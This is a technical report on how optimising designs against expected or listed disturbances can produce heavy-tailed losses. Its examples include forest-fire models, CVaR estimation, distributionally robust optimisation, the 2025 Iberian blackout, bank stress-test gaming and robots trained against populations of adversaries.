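Improving a design's average performance can make the tail of its losses heavier. *Highly optimized tolerance* (Carlson and Doyle, 1999) described how this happens even when the disturbances have a light tail. A designer concentrates limited resources where disturbances are most likely. Disturbances elsewhere are rare but do more damage because there is little protection against them, and the sizes of the resulting failures can follow a power law.

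Such systems perform very well under the disturbances their designers planned for, but they are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unplanned disturbances. Carlson and Doyle also expect them to have specialised structures and power-law failures. In a companion letter, also called *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they describe the power law as the least important of these features. As an example of the sensitivity, they mention computer networks, which can cope with losing a router but not with some software bugs.

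The letter's main example is an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. A spark lands at random and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. An algorithm plants trees one at a time, always in the cell that adds most to the expected number of surviving trees. Lines of empty cells form firebreaks without the algorithm being instructed to build them, closely spaced where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. On average, more than 90 per cent of the cells still have a tree after the fire. But if even one tree grows in a firebreak, the fire spreads into the next patch.

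### Sparks and firebreaks

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a smoother version of this model exactly. The forest has an area of 1, and firebreaks divide it into patches. One spark burns the whole patch where it lands, and the forester harvests the rest.

Let p(r) be the density of sparks at location r, and s(r) the area of the patch there. In two dimensions, the firebreak around a patch costs 2ag√s, where a is the cost per unit of length and g depends on the patch's shape. Dividing by the patch's area gives a cost of 2ag/√s per unit of forest, so the mean yield is

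$$Y = 1 - \int p(r)\,s(r)\,d^2r - \int \frac{2ag}{\sqrt{s(r)}}\,d^2r.$$

Enlarging the patches raises the expected burn at a rate of p and lowers the cost of firebreaks at a rate of ag s^(−3/2). The best design makes these rates equal everywhere, which gives s = (ag/p)^(2/3). In d dimensions the result is

$$s(r) = \left[\frac{ag}{p(r)}\right]^{d/(d+1)}.$$

In two dimensions, patches are therefore 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer.

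Now suppose that the sparks follow a Gaussian law, a two-dimensional bell curve. A fire is larger than s if the spark lands where the density is below ag s^(−3/2). For this curve, the chance of landing where the density is below some fraction of its peak equals that fraction, so one spark in 1,000 lands where the density is below a thousandth of the peak. The chance of a fire larger than s is therefore proportional to s^(−3/2), and the density of fire sizes falls as

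$$\rho(s) \propto s^{-5/2}.$$

This is a power law with a tail index of 1.5, even though a Gaussian distribution has a lighter tail than any exponential. Simulations on a 128-by-128 grid agreed well with the predicted slope. No fire can be larger than the forest, so the tail is heavy only up to that size.

Here the forester's assumed spark probabilities are correct, the design is the best possible, and the predicted average yield is right, so the overconfidence gap is zero. The large fires result from the objective, under which a huge fire is acceptable if it is rare enough.

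Losses are worse if the designer is wrong about where sparks land. In an invented forest with ag = 0.001, one ninth of the area receives eight ninths of the sparks. The spark density is 8 in that zone and 1/8 elsewhere, so the best patch size is 0.25 per cent of the forest in the first zone and 4 per cent in the second. The table compares this design with one that uses equal patches of 1 per cent, and all figures are shares of the forest.

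| Design | Cost of firebreaks | Average burn, expected sparks | Yield, expected sparks | Average burn, uniform sparks | Yield, uniform sparks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal patches | 2.0% | 1.0% | 97.0% | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| Optimised patches | 1.3% | 0.7% | 98.0% | 3.6% | 95.1% |

Optimisation gains one percentage point if the forester is right about the sparks and loses almost two if the sparks are uniform. Carlson and Doyle report a more severe result. In a forest optimised for Gaussian sparks, large fires become more common than small ones when the sparks are uniform instead.

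### A more cautious forester

Newman and colleagues' remedy is to change the objective. Instead of the average area saved, their cautious forester maximises the average of

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\kappa}}{\kappa}$$

for a fixed budget of firebreaks. (They write α for κ, which here would clash with the tail index.) With κ = 1, the forester cares only about the average. Lower values give more weight to large fires, and below zero the loss of the whole forest counts as infinitely bad. The best patches in two dimensions now satisfy

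$$\frac{s^{3/2}}{(1-s)^{1-\kappa}} = \frac{\lambda}{p},$$

where the budget determines the constant λ.

Small patches barely change, because 1 − s is close to 1. If κ = −5 and λ stays the same, a patch that would have covered 1 per cent of the forest covers 0.96 per cent, one that would have covered 25 per cent covers 14 per cent, and one that would have covered the whole forest covers 28 per cent. These smaller patches need more firebreaks, so under a fixed budget λ has to rise, which makes the patches somewhat larger than these figures. The power law still holds for small fires, but the chance of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest.

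On the 128 by 128 grid, the mean yield is 0.904 for the forester who cares only about the average, 0.900 for κ = −3 and 0.888 for κ = −5. Newman and colleagues consider this reduction small, but it is larger as a share of the average loss, which rises from 0.096 to 0.100 (4 per cent) for κ = −3 and to 0.112 (17 per cent) for κ = −5.

They also conjecture that smaller patches would limit the damage from a gap in a firebreak or a change in where sparks land. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

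Risk aversion makes severe losses of forest much rarer, but Newman and colleagues show that the forester's utility still has a power-law tail. With κ = −5, this tail has an index of 1.2, making it heavier than the original tail in area burned. The risk-averse forester minds severe losses so much that they still dominate utility despite being rare.

### Does the model describe real fires?

Newman and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes of real forest fires have a much heavier tail than their model predicts. In the model, the chance of a fire larger than s falls as s^(−3/2), but for real fires it falls roughly as s^(−1/2). When s doubles, the number of fires larger than s therefore falls to 35 per cent of its previous value in the model, but only to about 71 per cent in reality.

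Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, trace the difference to how the models treat firebreaks. The smooth model assumes that firebreaks are dense enough for patch size to vary continuously. An alternative model sorts fires into separate categories and divides a fixed budget among them. It gives the same relation between probability and size, p ∝ s^(−3/2), but p is now the probability of a whole category. If the categories are spread evenly over all sizes, the chance of a fire larger than s falls as s^(−1/2), which matches the data.

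That agreement depends on the spread of categories, which a single optimised system may not have. Manning and colleagues suggest that real records may mix data from many systems. They say they know of no clear real example of the smooth model. Carlson and Doyle had already warned that their original model was "at best remotely connected with forest management".

The small loss from caution may also be specific to this model. On a grid of N by N cells, a firebreak across the whole forest uses N of the N² cells, or 1/N of the area. Manning and colleagues note that on a large enough grid, the forester could therefore prevent practically all damage while giving up almost none of the forest. At N = 128, a firebreak takes up less than 0.8 per cent of it. The small area needed for firebreaks probably explains why caution leads to so little loss, and Newman and colleagues say in a note that the loss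 could be larger in other models or if firebreaks were expensive.

The model is still useful as a proof that a heavy tail can come from the objective alone. Estimating how much a particular system would gain from a cautious objective requires a model of that system.

### CVaR from 1,000 samples

The forester's utility function needs a known maximum loss, which many systems don't have. CVaR, the average cost in a stated worst fraction of cases, doesn't need one, but estimating it takes many samples. At the 99 per cent level, the CVaR of 1,000 sampled costs is the average of the ten highest. Deo and Murthy (2020), in *Optimizing Tail Risks Using an Importance Sampling Based Extrapolation for Heavy-Tailed Objectives*, say that estimating CVaR at this level to a given relative accuracy takes at least 100 times as many samples as estimating the mean.

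The shortage also affects the optimiser, which at each step calculates how a small change in the design would alter the average of the ten highest costs. The other 990 samples don't affect the direction of that step, although some may join the top ten after the design changes. A design with many adjustable settings can easily fit ten disturbances, so the optimiser's curse can be much stronger than for an average over all 1,000.

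If the costs follow a power law, a designer can estimate CVaR at a less extreme level and extrapolate. Let q be the share of cases in the tail, so that q = 0.01 at the 99 per cent level, and let q₀ be a larger share, such as 0.1. Far enough into the tail,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-q} \approx \left(\frac{q_0}{q}\right)^{1/\alpha} \mathrm{CVaR}_{1-q_0}.$$

The formula works because a power-law tail has the same shape at every scale. With α = 3, the average of the worst 1 per cent is 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times the average of the worst 10 per cent. Deo and Murthy estimate α from the same samples with the Hill estimator. The estimate for the worst 1 per cent then uses 100 of the 1,000 samples instead of ten.

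They argue that extrapolation should in principle need only q/q₀ as many samples as the usual method, or a tenth in this case. In a simulated problem with 50 variables, the usual method needed about 2,000 samples to match extrapolation with 250. They also chose portfolios of 12 stocks from simulated returns, minimising the average loss on the worst 0.5 per cent of days. With 400 days of data, the usual method relies on only the two worst days. Extrapolation gave a relative error of about 17 per cent, and the usual method needed more than 1,600 days to do as well.

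The gain was smaller on actual stock returns, where extrapolation reduced the variance of the CVaR estimate from 303 to 162. Errors in α probably explain part of the difference. For 1,000 draws from an exact Pareto law with α = 3, the standard error is about 21 per cent for the usual method and 13 per cent for extrapolation. This improvement is equivalent to using two and a half times as many samples, rather than ten times as many.

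To extrapolate from the 90 per cent level to the 99 per cent level, Deo and Murthy's algorithm multiplies the direction of improvement at 90 per cent by a positive number. In a convex problem, the optimiser therefore reaches the design that minimises CVaR at 90 per cent, and the extrapolation affects only the reported risk.

That is a good bargain if every design has the same tail index. In Deo and Murthy's theory, every portfolio contains some of each asset, so the asset with the heaviest tail sets the index for all of them. In other problems, the 90 per cent level can favour the wrong design:

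| Pareto costs | CVaR at 90% | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5, minimum 0.4 | 5.6 | 25.9 |
| α = 3, minimum 2 | 6.5 | 13.9 |

An optimiser working at the 90 per cent level would choose the first design, which is almost twice as bad at 99 per cent. Extrapolating each design's CVaR separately and comparing the results would give the right ranking if the estimates of α were good enough. Deo and Murthy's guarantees require a finite variance, so they wouldn't cover the first design. No version of the method can account for a kind of failure that occurs only at costs beyond those sampled.

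### Guarding against nearby distributions

Another approach is to distrust the assumed distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation, which Sutter and colleagues used against out-of-sample disappointment, chooses the design with the lowest average cost under the worst distribution in some set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the problem in a form equivalent to

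$$\min_x \; \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{q}[J(x, Y)],$$

where q is now a distribution of disturbances. The set 𝒫 usually contains every distribution within a distance r of the assumed distribution p, and the result depends heavily on how the designer measures distance.

A common choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln \frac{q(Y)}{p(Y)}\right],$$

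which measures how strongly q changes the probabilities in p. Write Z for the cost of a fixed design. A classical formula by Donsker and Varadhan, which Kuhn and colleagues prove, implies that for every λ > 0 and every q within distance r,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[Z] \le \lambda r + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{Z/\lambda}\big].$$

Minimising the right-hand side over all λ gives the worst-case mean. If Z is exponential with mean 1 and r = 0.1, the worst-case mean is about 1.52. If Z has a heavy tail, the average of e^(Z/λ) is infinite for every λ, so the bound is infinite too.

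A direct construction confirms that the worst-case mean really is infinite. Raise the chance of a cost above t from S(t) to some larger number w, and scale down all other probabilities to compensate. For a high threshold, this uses up a distance of about w ln(1/S(t)), so w can be roughly r/ln(1/S(t)). The costs above t then contribute at least

$$t\,w \approx \frac{r\,t}{\ln(1/S(t))}$$

to the mean. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/S(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this contribution has no limit.

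A Pareto law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of 1 has a mean of 3. An exact calculation shows that a distance of r = 0.1 allows the chance of a cost above one million to rise from one in a billion to one in 147, which adds at least about 6,800 to the mean. The same distance allows a 0.4 per cent chance of a cost above one billion, which adds at least four million. The increase has no limit as the cost threshold rises, so every design with a heavy tail gets a score of infinity, and the objective cannot be used to choose between them.

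In practice, designers often build the neighbourhood around a list of sampled disturbances. A distribution within a finite Kullback–Leibler distance of the list can only change the weights of those disturbances, so the worst-case mean is finite only because it can't exceed the highest loss on the list. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) points out that if the true distribution is continuous, such a neighbourhood never contains it, whatever the samples.

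Other divergences can keep the worst-case mean finite for some heavy tails. The *chi-squared divergence* penalises large increases in probability more heavily, and a formula in Kuhn and colleagues' survey implies that the worst-case mean is then finite whenever the cost has a finite variance. This includes power laws with α > 2, but not the Pareto law discussed earlier.

### Moving probability instead of reweighting it

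The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other. Kuhn and colleagues compare the distributions to piles of sand, where work is the amount of sand moved multiplied by how far it travels. A neighbourhood of radius 0.1 therefore allows 1 per cent of the probability to move ten units, or 0.01 per cent to move 1,000 units.

If the cost is convex in the disturbance, has a maximum slope L and is defined for disturbances of any size, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case mean is

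$$\mathbb{E}_p[J(x, Y)] + rL.$$

The adversary gains nothing here by moving probability further, because it can then move less of it. The worst-case mean is therefore finite whenever the ordinary mean is, even under a heavy tail. If the cost is the size of the disturbance, the Pareto law's mean rises from 3 to 3.1. But if the cost grows with the square of the disturbance, the adversary can raise the mean without limit by moving a tiny probability very far.

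Moving probability can also put weight on disturbances that aren't on the list. In the invented grid, the operator lists only the eight conditions with at most one line out. Their average cost is 3.75 and the highest is 7, so no Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the list gives a mean above 7. If the Wasserstein distance between two conditions is the number of lines whose state differs, then with r = 0.1 the adversary can move a probability of 0.1 from "B out", which costs 3, to "B and G out", which costs 38. This raises the worst-case mean to 3.75 + 0.1 × 35 = 7.25, much closer to the true average of 8.

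The operator still has to discover that losing B and G together is so damaging. The cost of a grid is not convex in its outages, so no simple formula gives the answer. If the adversary's search missed the pair, it would underestimate the worst case and the guarantee would not hold.

Adversarial training of image classifiers is a special case. Kuhn and colleagues show that if no probability mass may move further than a distance r, the worst-case mean loss equals the average of the highest loss within r of each sample. Mądry and colleagues used this objective, which covers small changes to known images but not images unlike any in the sample.

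*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) compares how each neighbourhood affects the chance of an extreme cost. Around a power law, the highest probability that a Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood allows for a cost above t falls only as 1/ln t. For a Wasserstein neighbourhood, it falls as r/t. The table shows both bounds for the Pareto law with r = 0.1. Because the two radii measure different things, the relevant comparison is how quickly each column falls.

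| Cost above | Assumed chance | Highest chance, Kullback–Leibler | Highest chance, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 278 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 84 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 147 | 1 in 8.9 million |

Birghila and colleagues also consider Wasserstein distances that measure the gap between costs y and z as |yˢ − zˢ|, where the designer chooses s. The worst-case tail index is then s whenever the assumed distribution's index is larger than s. Far enough into the tail, the designer's choice of distance determines the result, rather than the data.

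Birghila and colleagues tried the method on 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, each above one million kroner. The fitted tail index was 2.03. With s = 1.5, the worst-case tail was only slightly heavier than the edge of the ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, and other values of s gave similar results over the range they examined. They take this as a sign that the fitted model was good. But they set the radius to the distance between the fitted model and the observed claims, so it reflects how well the model describes those 11 years and does not allow for later changes in fire risk.

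## Fixed lists of contingencies in power grids and bank stress tests

Grid operators have planned against lists of predicted failures for decades, and bank supervisors adopted the method after the 2008 financial crisis. Failing a listed test can be costly in both fields, so operators and banks have a reason to prepare specifically for the listed failures.

### The N−1 rule

Most transmission operators follow the *N−1 rule*, under which a grid with N lines, transformers and generators in service must keep working after it loses any one of them. The European regulation that defines contingency lists also requires operators to include combined failures with a common cause if the weather makes them much more likely or if their effects would be severe.

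Limiting the list to single outages keeps it short. A grid with 80 elements has 80 possible single outages, 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples. A grid with 10,000 elements has about 50 million pairs.

Most outages also involve only one element. If each of 80 elements is out 0.1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are out for about 26 hours a year. Operators reduce the danger further by adjusting the grid after each loss so that it can survive another. But real outages are often not independent, because the lines that pick up a lost line's power may overload and trip in turn. A single outage that passed the simulation can still start such a *cascade* if the simulation left out one of the later steps.

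### How large blackouts get

Blackout sizes appear to have a heavy tail even in grids run under rules like N−1. Carreras, Newman, Dobson and colleagues (2004) found power-law tails in several measures of blackout size in 15 years of North American records (*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*). Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) put the exponent of the probability density between about −1.3 and −2, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.3 and 1 (*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*).

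That is a very heavy tail. If the index is 0.5 and the largest possible blackout is 1,000 times the size of the smallest, the largest 7 per cent of blackouts account for 71 per cent of all the power lost. The estimates are rough because 15 years of data include few of the largest blackouts. The power law also has to stop at some size, since a grid can't lose more than its total demand.

Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2003) explored a possible cause in *Blackout Mitigation Assessment in Power Transmission Systems*. In their simulated grid, demand grows slowly and engineers strengthen the lines involved in each blackout. In one experiment, they assumed that operators could always deal with a few overloaded lines, so lines failed only when many were overloaded at once. Small blackouts became rarer, but large ones became more frequent. A likely reason is that small blackouts had been prompting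 upgrades. Without those upgrades, rising demand used up the spare capacity until a large failure occurred.

Unlike highly optimised tolerance, this model produces a heavy tail without anyone optimising the whole grid. The result depends on engineers strengthening lines only after a blackout. If an operator upgraded lines as demand approached their limits, spare capacity would no longer depend on small blackouts. Historical data can't show how much N−1 itself contributes to the tail, because there is no record of the same grids run without it.

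### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to several interacting problems with voltage control.

Grid voltage depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Producing it raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one produces it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

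Half an hour before the blackout, power flows began to oscillate. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure, which included reconnecting lines and cutting Spain's exports to France. The oscillations stopped, but the lines now carried less power and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, devices that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage. They had to reconnect the reactors manually, and only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32.

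Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants then cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. A transformer near Granada then disconnected because of high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected, and another 928 MW followed within two seconds, as each loss raised the voltage and made the next more likely.

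The last line of defence in both countries was a set of automatic systems built for the failure their designers had predicted, a shortage of generation. When generation was lost, they disconnected customers as intended. But Bialek points out that this also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power and reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose further, worsening the failure that was actually under way.

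### Did the grid meet its security criteria?

The grid seems to have been N−1 secure on the morning of the blackout. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that it met the rule in all the operators' coordination calculations, although the ENTSO-E briefing doesn't mention the rule. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the panel's earlier factual report, adds that a generator in Andalusia had become unavailable the night before. The Spanish operator ran security assessments in the morning and concluded that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

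Voltages were also within Spain's limits before the cascade, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, while the common European limit was 420 kV. Some generators were required to stay connected only up to 435 kV, so the grid could be within its limits with no margin left.

The panel also found that some conventional generators did not provide the expected reactive power, and that many plants' protection settings did not follow the rules. Digital Substation reports at least ten disconnections that violated the applicable requirements.

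Whether the operator itself complied is still disputed. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) found that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled than on any other day of 2025, and says it is unclear whether the required minimum was running. The Spanish power companies that paid for the review, Iberdrola and Endesa, have an interest in the answer. So does the operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), which says the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". According to Bialek, Spain's regulator opened proceedings against both the operator and power companies in April 2026.

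Red Eléctrica's description fits the whole sequence better than its beginning. The first major disconnection was one transformer carrying 355 MW, the kind of loss N−1 is meant to cover. The standard list did not cover generator disconnections that raised the voltage and so caused more generators to disconnect. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe.

A longer list of outages might not have helped. ESIG's slides show that the voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kV when it disconnected, below even the stricter European limit. In a simulator built on the assumption that every plant followed the rules, that transformer and the plants behind it would have stayed connected. Rooftop solar was another gap, because operators could neither see nor control it. Much of the failure was model error, which no search through that simulator would have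 found.

The cascade was unprecedented in Europe, but there were warning signs. EPRI describes years of high voltages in Spain that frequently caused disconnections, and Power Magazine reports that the panel saw similar root causes in a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the collapse.

Fixed thresholds also affected what counted as a warning. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, notes that the earlier oscillations met none of the criteria on Europe's incident scale. Even the overvoltage in Spain during the collapse didn't qualify as a voltage violation, because it lasted 16 seconds and the scale requires more than 30.

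### Stress tests and the banks' own models

A bank stress test estimates how much *capital*, the cushion that absorbs losses, a bank would have left after a severe recession. The supervisor writes a *scenario*, a path for variables such as unemployment, economic growth and property prices. The bank's portfolio is the design, the scenario is the disturbance and the loss of capital is the cost. The set of predicted failures often includes only one severe scenario.

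In the European tests of 2014 and 2016, each bank used its own models to estimate its losses in the scenario, following a common method and subject to checks by supervisors. A bank could therefore improve its result by changing its model, without making its portfolio safer. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked for signs of this at 50 banks. They used published loss rates to estimate how each bank's model responded to growth, unemployment and inflation, then applied each year's models to the other year's test. The table gives total loan losses in the severe scenario, in billions of euros.

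| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | 254 | 237 |
| 2016 models | 387 | 179 |

In both the 2014 and 2016 stress tests, the models banks used that year produced lower losses than the models they used in the other year. The banks would have reported 33 per cent higher losses in 2016 if they had used their 2014 models. For the ten banks that gained most from the model changes, the difference in losses averaged 15 per cent of their highest-quality capital.

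The model changes also varied with how the new scenario affected each bank. If the scenario would have raised a bank's losses by 10 per cent under its old model, the changes typically lowered them by about 13 per cent, after adjusting for changes in how risky its loans were.

Some of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. A model's estimates are noisier in a scenario it was not fitted to, and the formula used here tends to turn that extra noise into higher average losses. An error in a bank's estimated 2014 model can also make both the new scenario look harsher and the model change look more favourable, which would create part of the bank-by-bank relationship.

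The market reaction is harder to explain that way. Banks with larger reductions from model changes saw their share prices rise more when the results came out, but the cost of insuring their debt against default also rose more. Niepmann and Stebunovs infer that investors expected lower capital requirements rather than safer loans. However, the new models were no worse at predicting actual losses, explaining 50 per cent of the variation compared with 48 per cent for the old ones. Banks may have chosen the more favourable of several reasonable models, which would produce selection error even if no single model was obviously wrong.

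### The bank failures of 2023

US supervisors run their own models, which removes that opportunity, but they still have to choose the scenario and the banks to test. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three large US banks, failed between March and May 2023. The Federal Reserve had raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 4.5 per cent in a year, which reduced the value of bonds and fixed-rate loans that banks already held.

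The Federal Reserve's main severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 both instead described a deep recession with short-term interest rates at or near zero. The 2023 test included an additional shock with higher inflation, but that shock covered only the largest banks' trading portfolios and did not affect their capital requirements.

None of the three banks had been through the Federal Reserve's test. Silicon Valley Bank had grown quickly and was not due for its first test until 2024. Signature and First Republic were exempt because the test applies to holding companies and they had none. The test therefore had gaps in both its scenarios and the banks it covered, and adding the missing scenarios alone would not have tested any of the three.

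Even a scenario with rising rates might have missed the danger at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its equity, and accounting rules kept those losses out of its reported capital. The test also measures capital over more than two years, while depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. A better scenario would also have needed a different cost function, one that counted unrealised losses and sudden withdrawals.

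### Should banks see the test in advance?

American banks have long complained that the test is secretive and its results erratic. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has also criticised its "limited transparency" and "unreasonable year-over-year volatility", according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), which is published by a bankers' association that sued over the tests. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on its models, its framework for designing scenarios and the 2026 scenarios.

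Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposals, arguing in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) that disclosure would let banks game the test and turn it into an "ossified exercise". This is the minimax problem again, because a bank that knows the scenario before the supervisor measures its portfolio can move towards assets that happen to lose little under it. Disclosing the scenario only after that measurement would prevent this adjustment.

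Supporters of disclosure say it makes the test fairer and helps the Federal Reserve find mistakes in its models. They also have an answer to the gaming argument. A supervisor quoted by GARP (2026), a risk managers' association, says regular examinations can detect suspicious changes in banks' portfolios. That could work for large shifts made just before a test, but a bank that gradually built its business around risks the scenarios rarely include would be harder to detect.

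The final scenarios for the 2026 stress test were close to the published drafts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). The Federal Reserve kept existing capital requirements until 2027. Barr (2026) dissented from this freeze in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* and saw it as the stagnation predicted earlier. In June, Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that total capital had fallen by the smallest amount since a reform of the tests in 2020. Safer banks, a milder scenario or preparation for the published scenario could each explain the small fall.

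*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, with Barr voting against. The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. According to 鲍's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, capital requirements will also use the average of two years' results.

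The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements. Averaging alone could do that. If Rₜ is the result in year t, the averaged requirement changes by

$$\frac{R_t + R_{t-1}}{2} - \frac{R_{t-1} + R_{t-2}}{2} = \frac{R_t - R_{t-2}}{2}.$$

If results vary independently around a steady level, the averaged requirement typically changes half as much as the results do from one test to the next. Averaging reduces noise, and therefore the reward for a lucky result, but it also delays the response to real danger, because a lasting rise in a bank's risk has only half its effect on the requirement in the first year.

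### Why keep a fixed list?

A fixed list gives everyone the same test. An inspector can repeat it, a company can plan for it, and a regulator can penalise a failure without arguing about which disturbances were fair. Niepmann and Stebunovs could detect the changes in banks' models only because all the banks had faced the same scenarios and published detailed results. In Spain, the panel could identify faulty protection settings because it could compare them with written requirements.

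The list still needs to be enforced. Spain's rule on reactive power, for example, had no financial penalty for generators that ignored it, according to ENTSO-E. A regulator can also use an enforceable test alongside less predictable ones. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, would go further and stop using the stress test to set capital requirements. Wallstreetcn reports that he would rather supervisors used it flexibly to look for weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then find the test harder to prepare for, but also harder to contest.

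The record of past failures is a poor guide to how well fixed lists work. Suppose a list covers 99 per cent of the events that could cause a blackout, and the grid survives all of them. Every blackout will then come from the remaining 1 per cent. Someone who studies only blackouts will conclude that the list always misses what matters, even though it has prevented nearly all the blackouts that could have happened.

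Banks' survival can also make stress tests look more effective than they are. The largest US banks took the tests and survived 2023, while three banks that had not taken them failed. But the largest banks also faced stricter rules on capital and liquidity, and some gained deposits from customers leaving smaller banks. Nobody can observe how the largest banks would have fared without the tests.

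## Ensembles and populations of adversaries

A bank that faces the Federal Reserve's two market shocks gains nothing by preparing for one if the other then hurts it more. Researchers apply the same idea when they train robots, image classifiers and language models against several adversaries at once. An optimiser could exploit the quirks of any one adversary, but the same trick may not work on the others.

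### Mixed strategies

Training against an adversary is a *zero-sum game*, because whatever the designer loses the adversary gains. A side that chooses among its options at random, with fixed probabilities, plays a *mixed strategy*. Let J(x, aⱼ) be the average cost of design x against adversary aⱼ, and let qⱼ be the probability of meeting that adversary. For a finished design, the hardest mixture puts all its weight on the most damaging adversary:

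$$\max_q \sum_j q_j\, J(x, a_j) = \max_j J(x, a_j).$$

Mixing adversaries matters while the designer can still respond. For example, a robot that leans into a known wind will walk carefully if the wind may come from either direction. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both sides have finitely many options and can mix them, neither gains by moving second. A designer who trains against the hardest mixture therefore can't report the falsely low loss that comes from preparing for one known opponent.

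Finding that mixture is harder. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes methods that train against every adversary in a population equally often, and others that favour some of them. A more elaborate method, *double oracle*, repeatedly adds a best response to the current mixture and then recalculates the weights, which reduces the effect of duplicate adversaries. If four of five adversaries converge on the same failure, equal weights devote 80 per cent of training to that failure, whereas recalculated weights can shift towards the fifth adversary.

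Equal weights also let good results against weak adversaries hide a bad result against a strong one. Suppose one design has losses of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 20 against five adversaries, and another loses 6 against each. The first design has the lower average loss, 5.6 compared with 6. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) instead averages over the worst k adversaries. With k = 2, the average loss is 11 for the first design and 6 for the second. This is again CVaR, taken over adversaries instead of disturbances.

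### Robots trained against a population

Vinitsky and colleagues tried the simplest version, with equal weights, on three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. At every step, an adversary adds its own commands to the robot's, with at most a quarter of the strength. The training program picks one adversary at random for each attempt at walking, and that adversary learns only from the attempts it takes part in. In this report's notation, the objective is

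$$\min_x \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a_i} J(x, a_i).$$

If every adversary solved its own problem perfectly, all n terms would be equal and the population would be no harder than a single adversary. Any benefit must therefore come from imperfect adversaries making different mistakes during training. The objective doesn't reward them for being different, but they start from different random weights and learn from different attempts, which Vinitsky and colleagues found sufficient.

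They then repeated the training from several random starting points and swapped the adversaries between runs. Robots trained against one adversary scored well against it and very badly against adversaries from other runs. Robots trained against three adversaries did well against nearly all of them, but that could mean the three adversaries were weaker. Eight tests that changed the friction of different body parts are more convincing, because the adversaries probably couldn't imitate those changes. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

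| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Using several adversaries instead of one made a large difference only for Hopper. For Ant, three adversaries did 2 per cent better than one, and five did no better than one.

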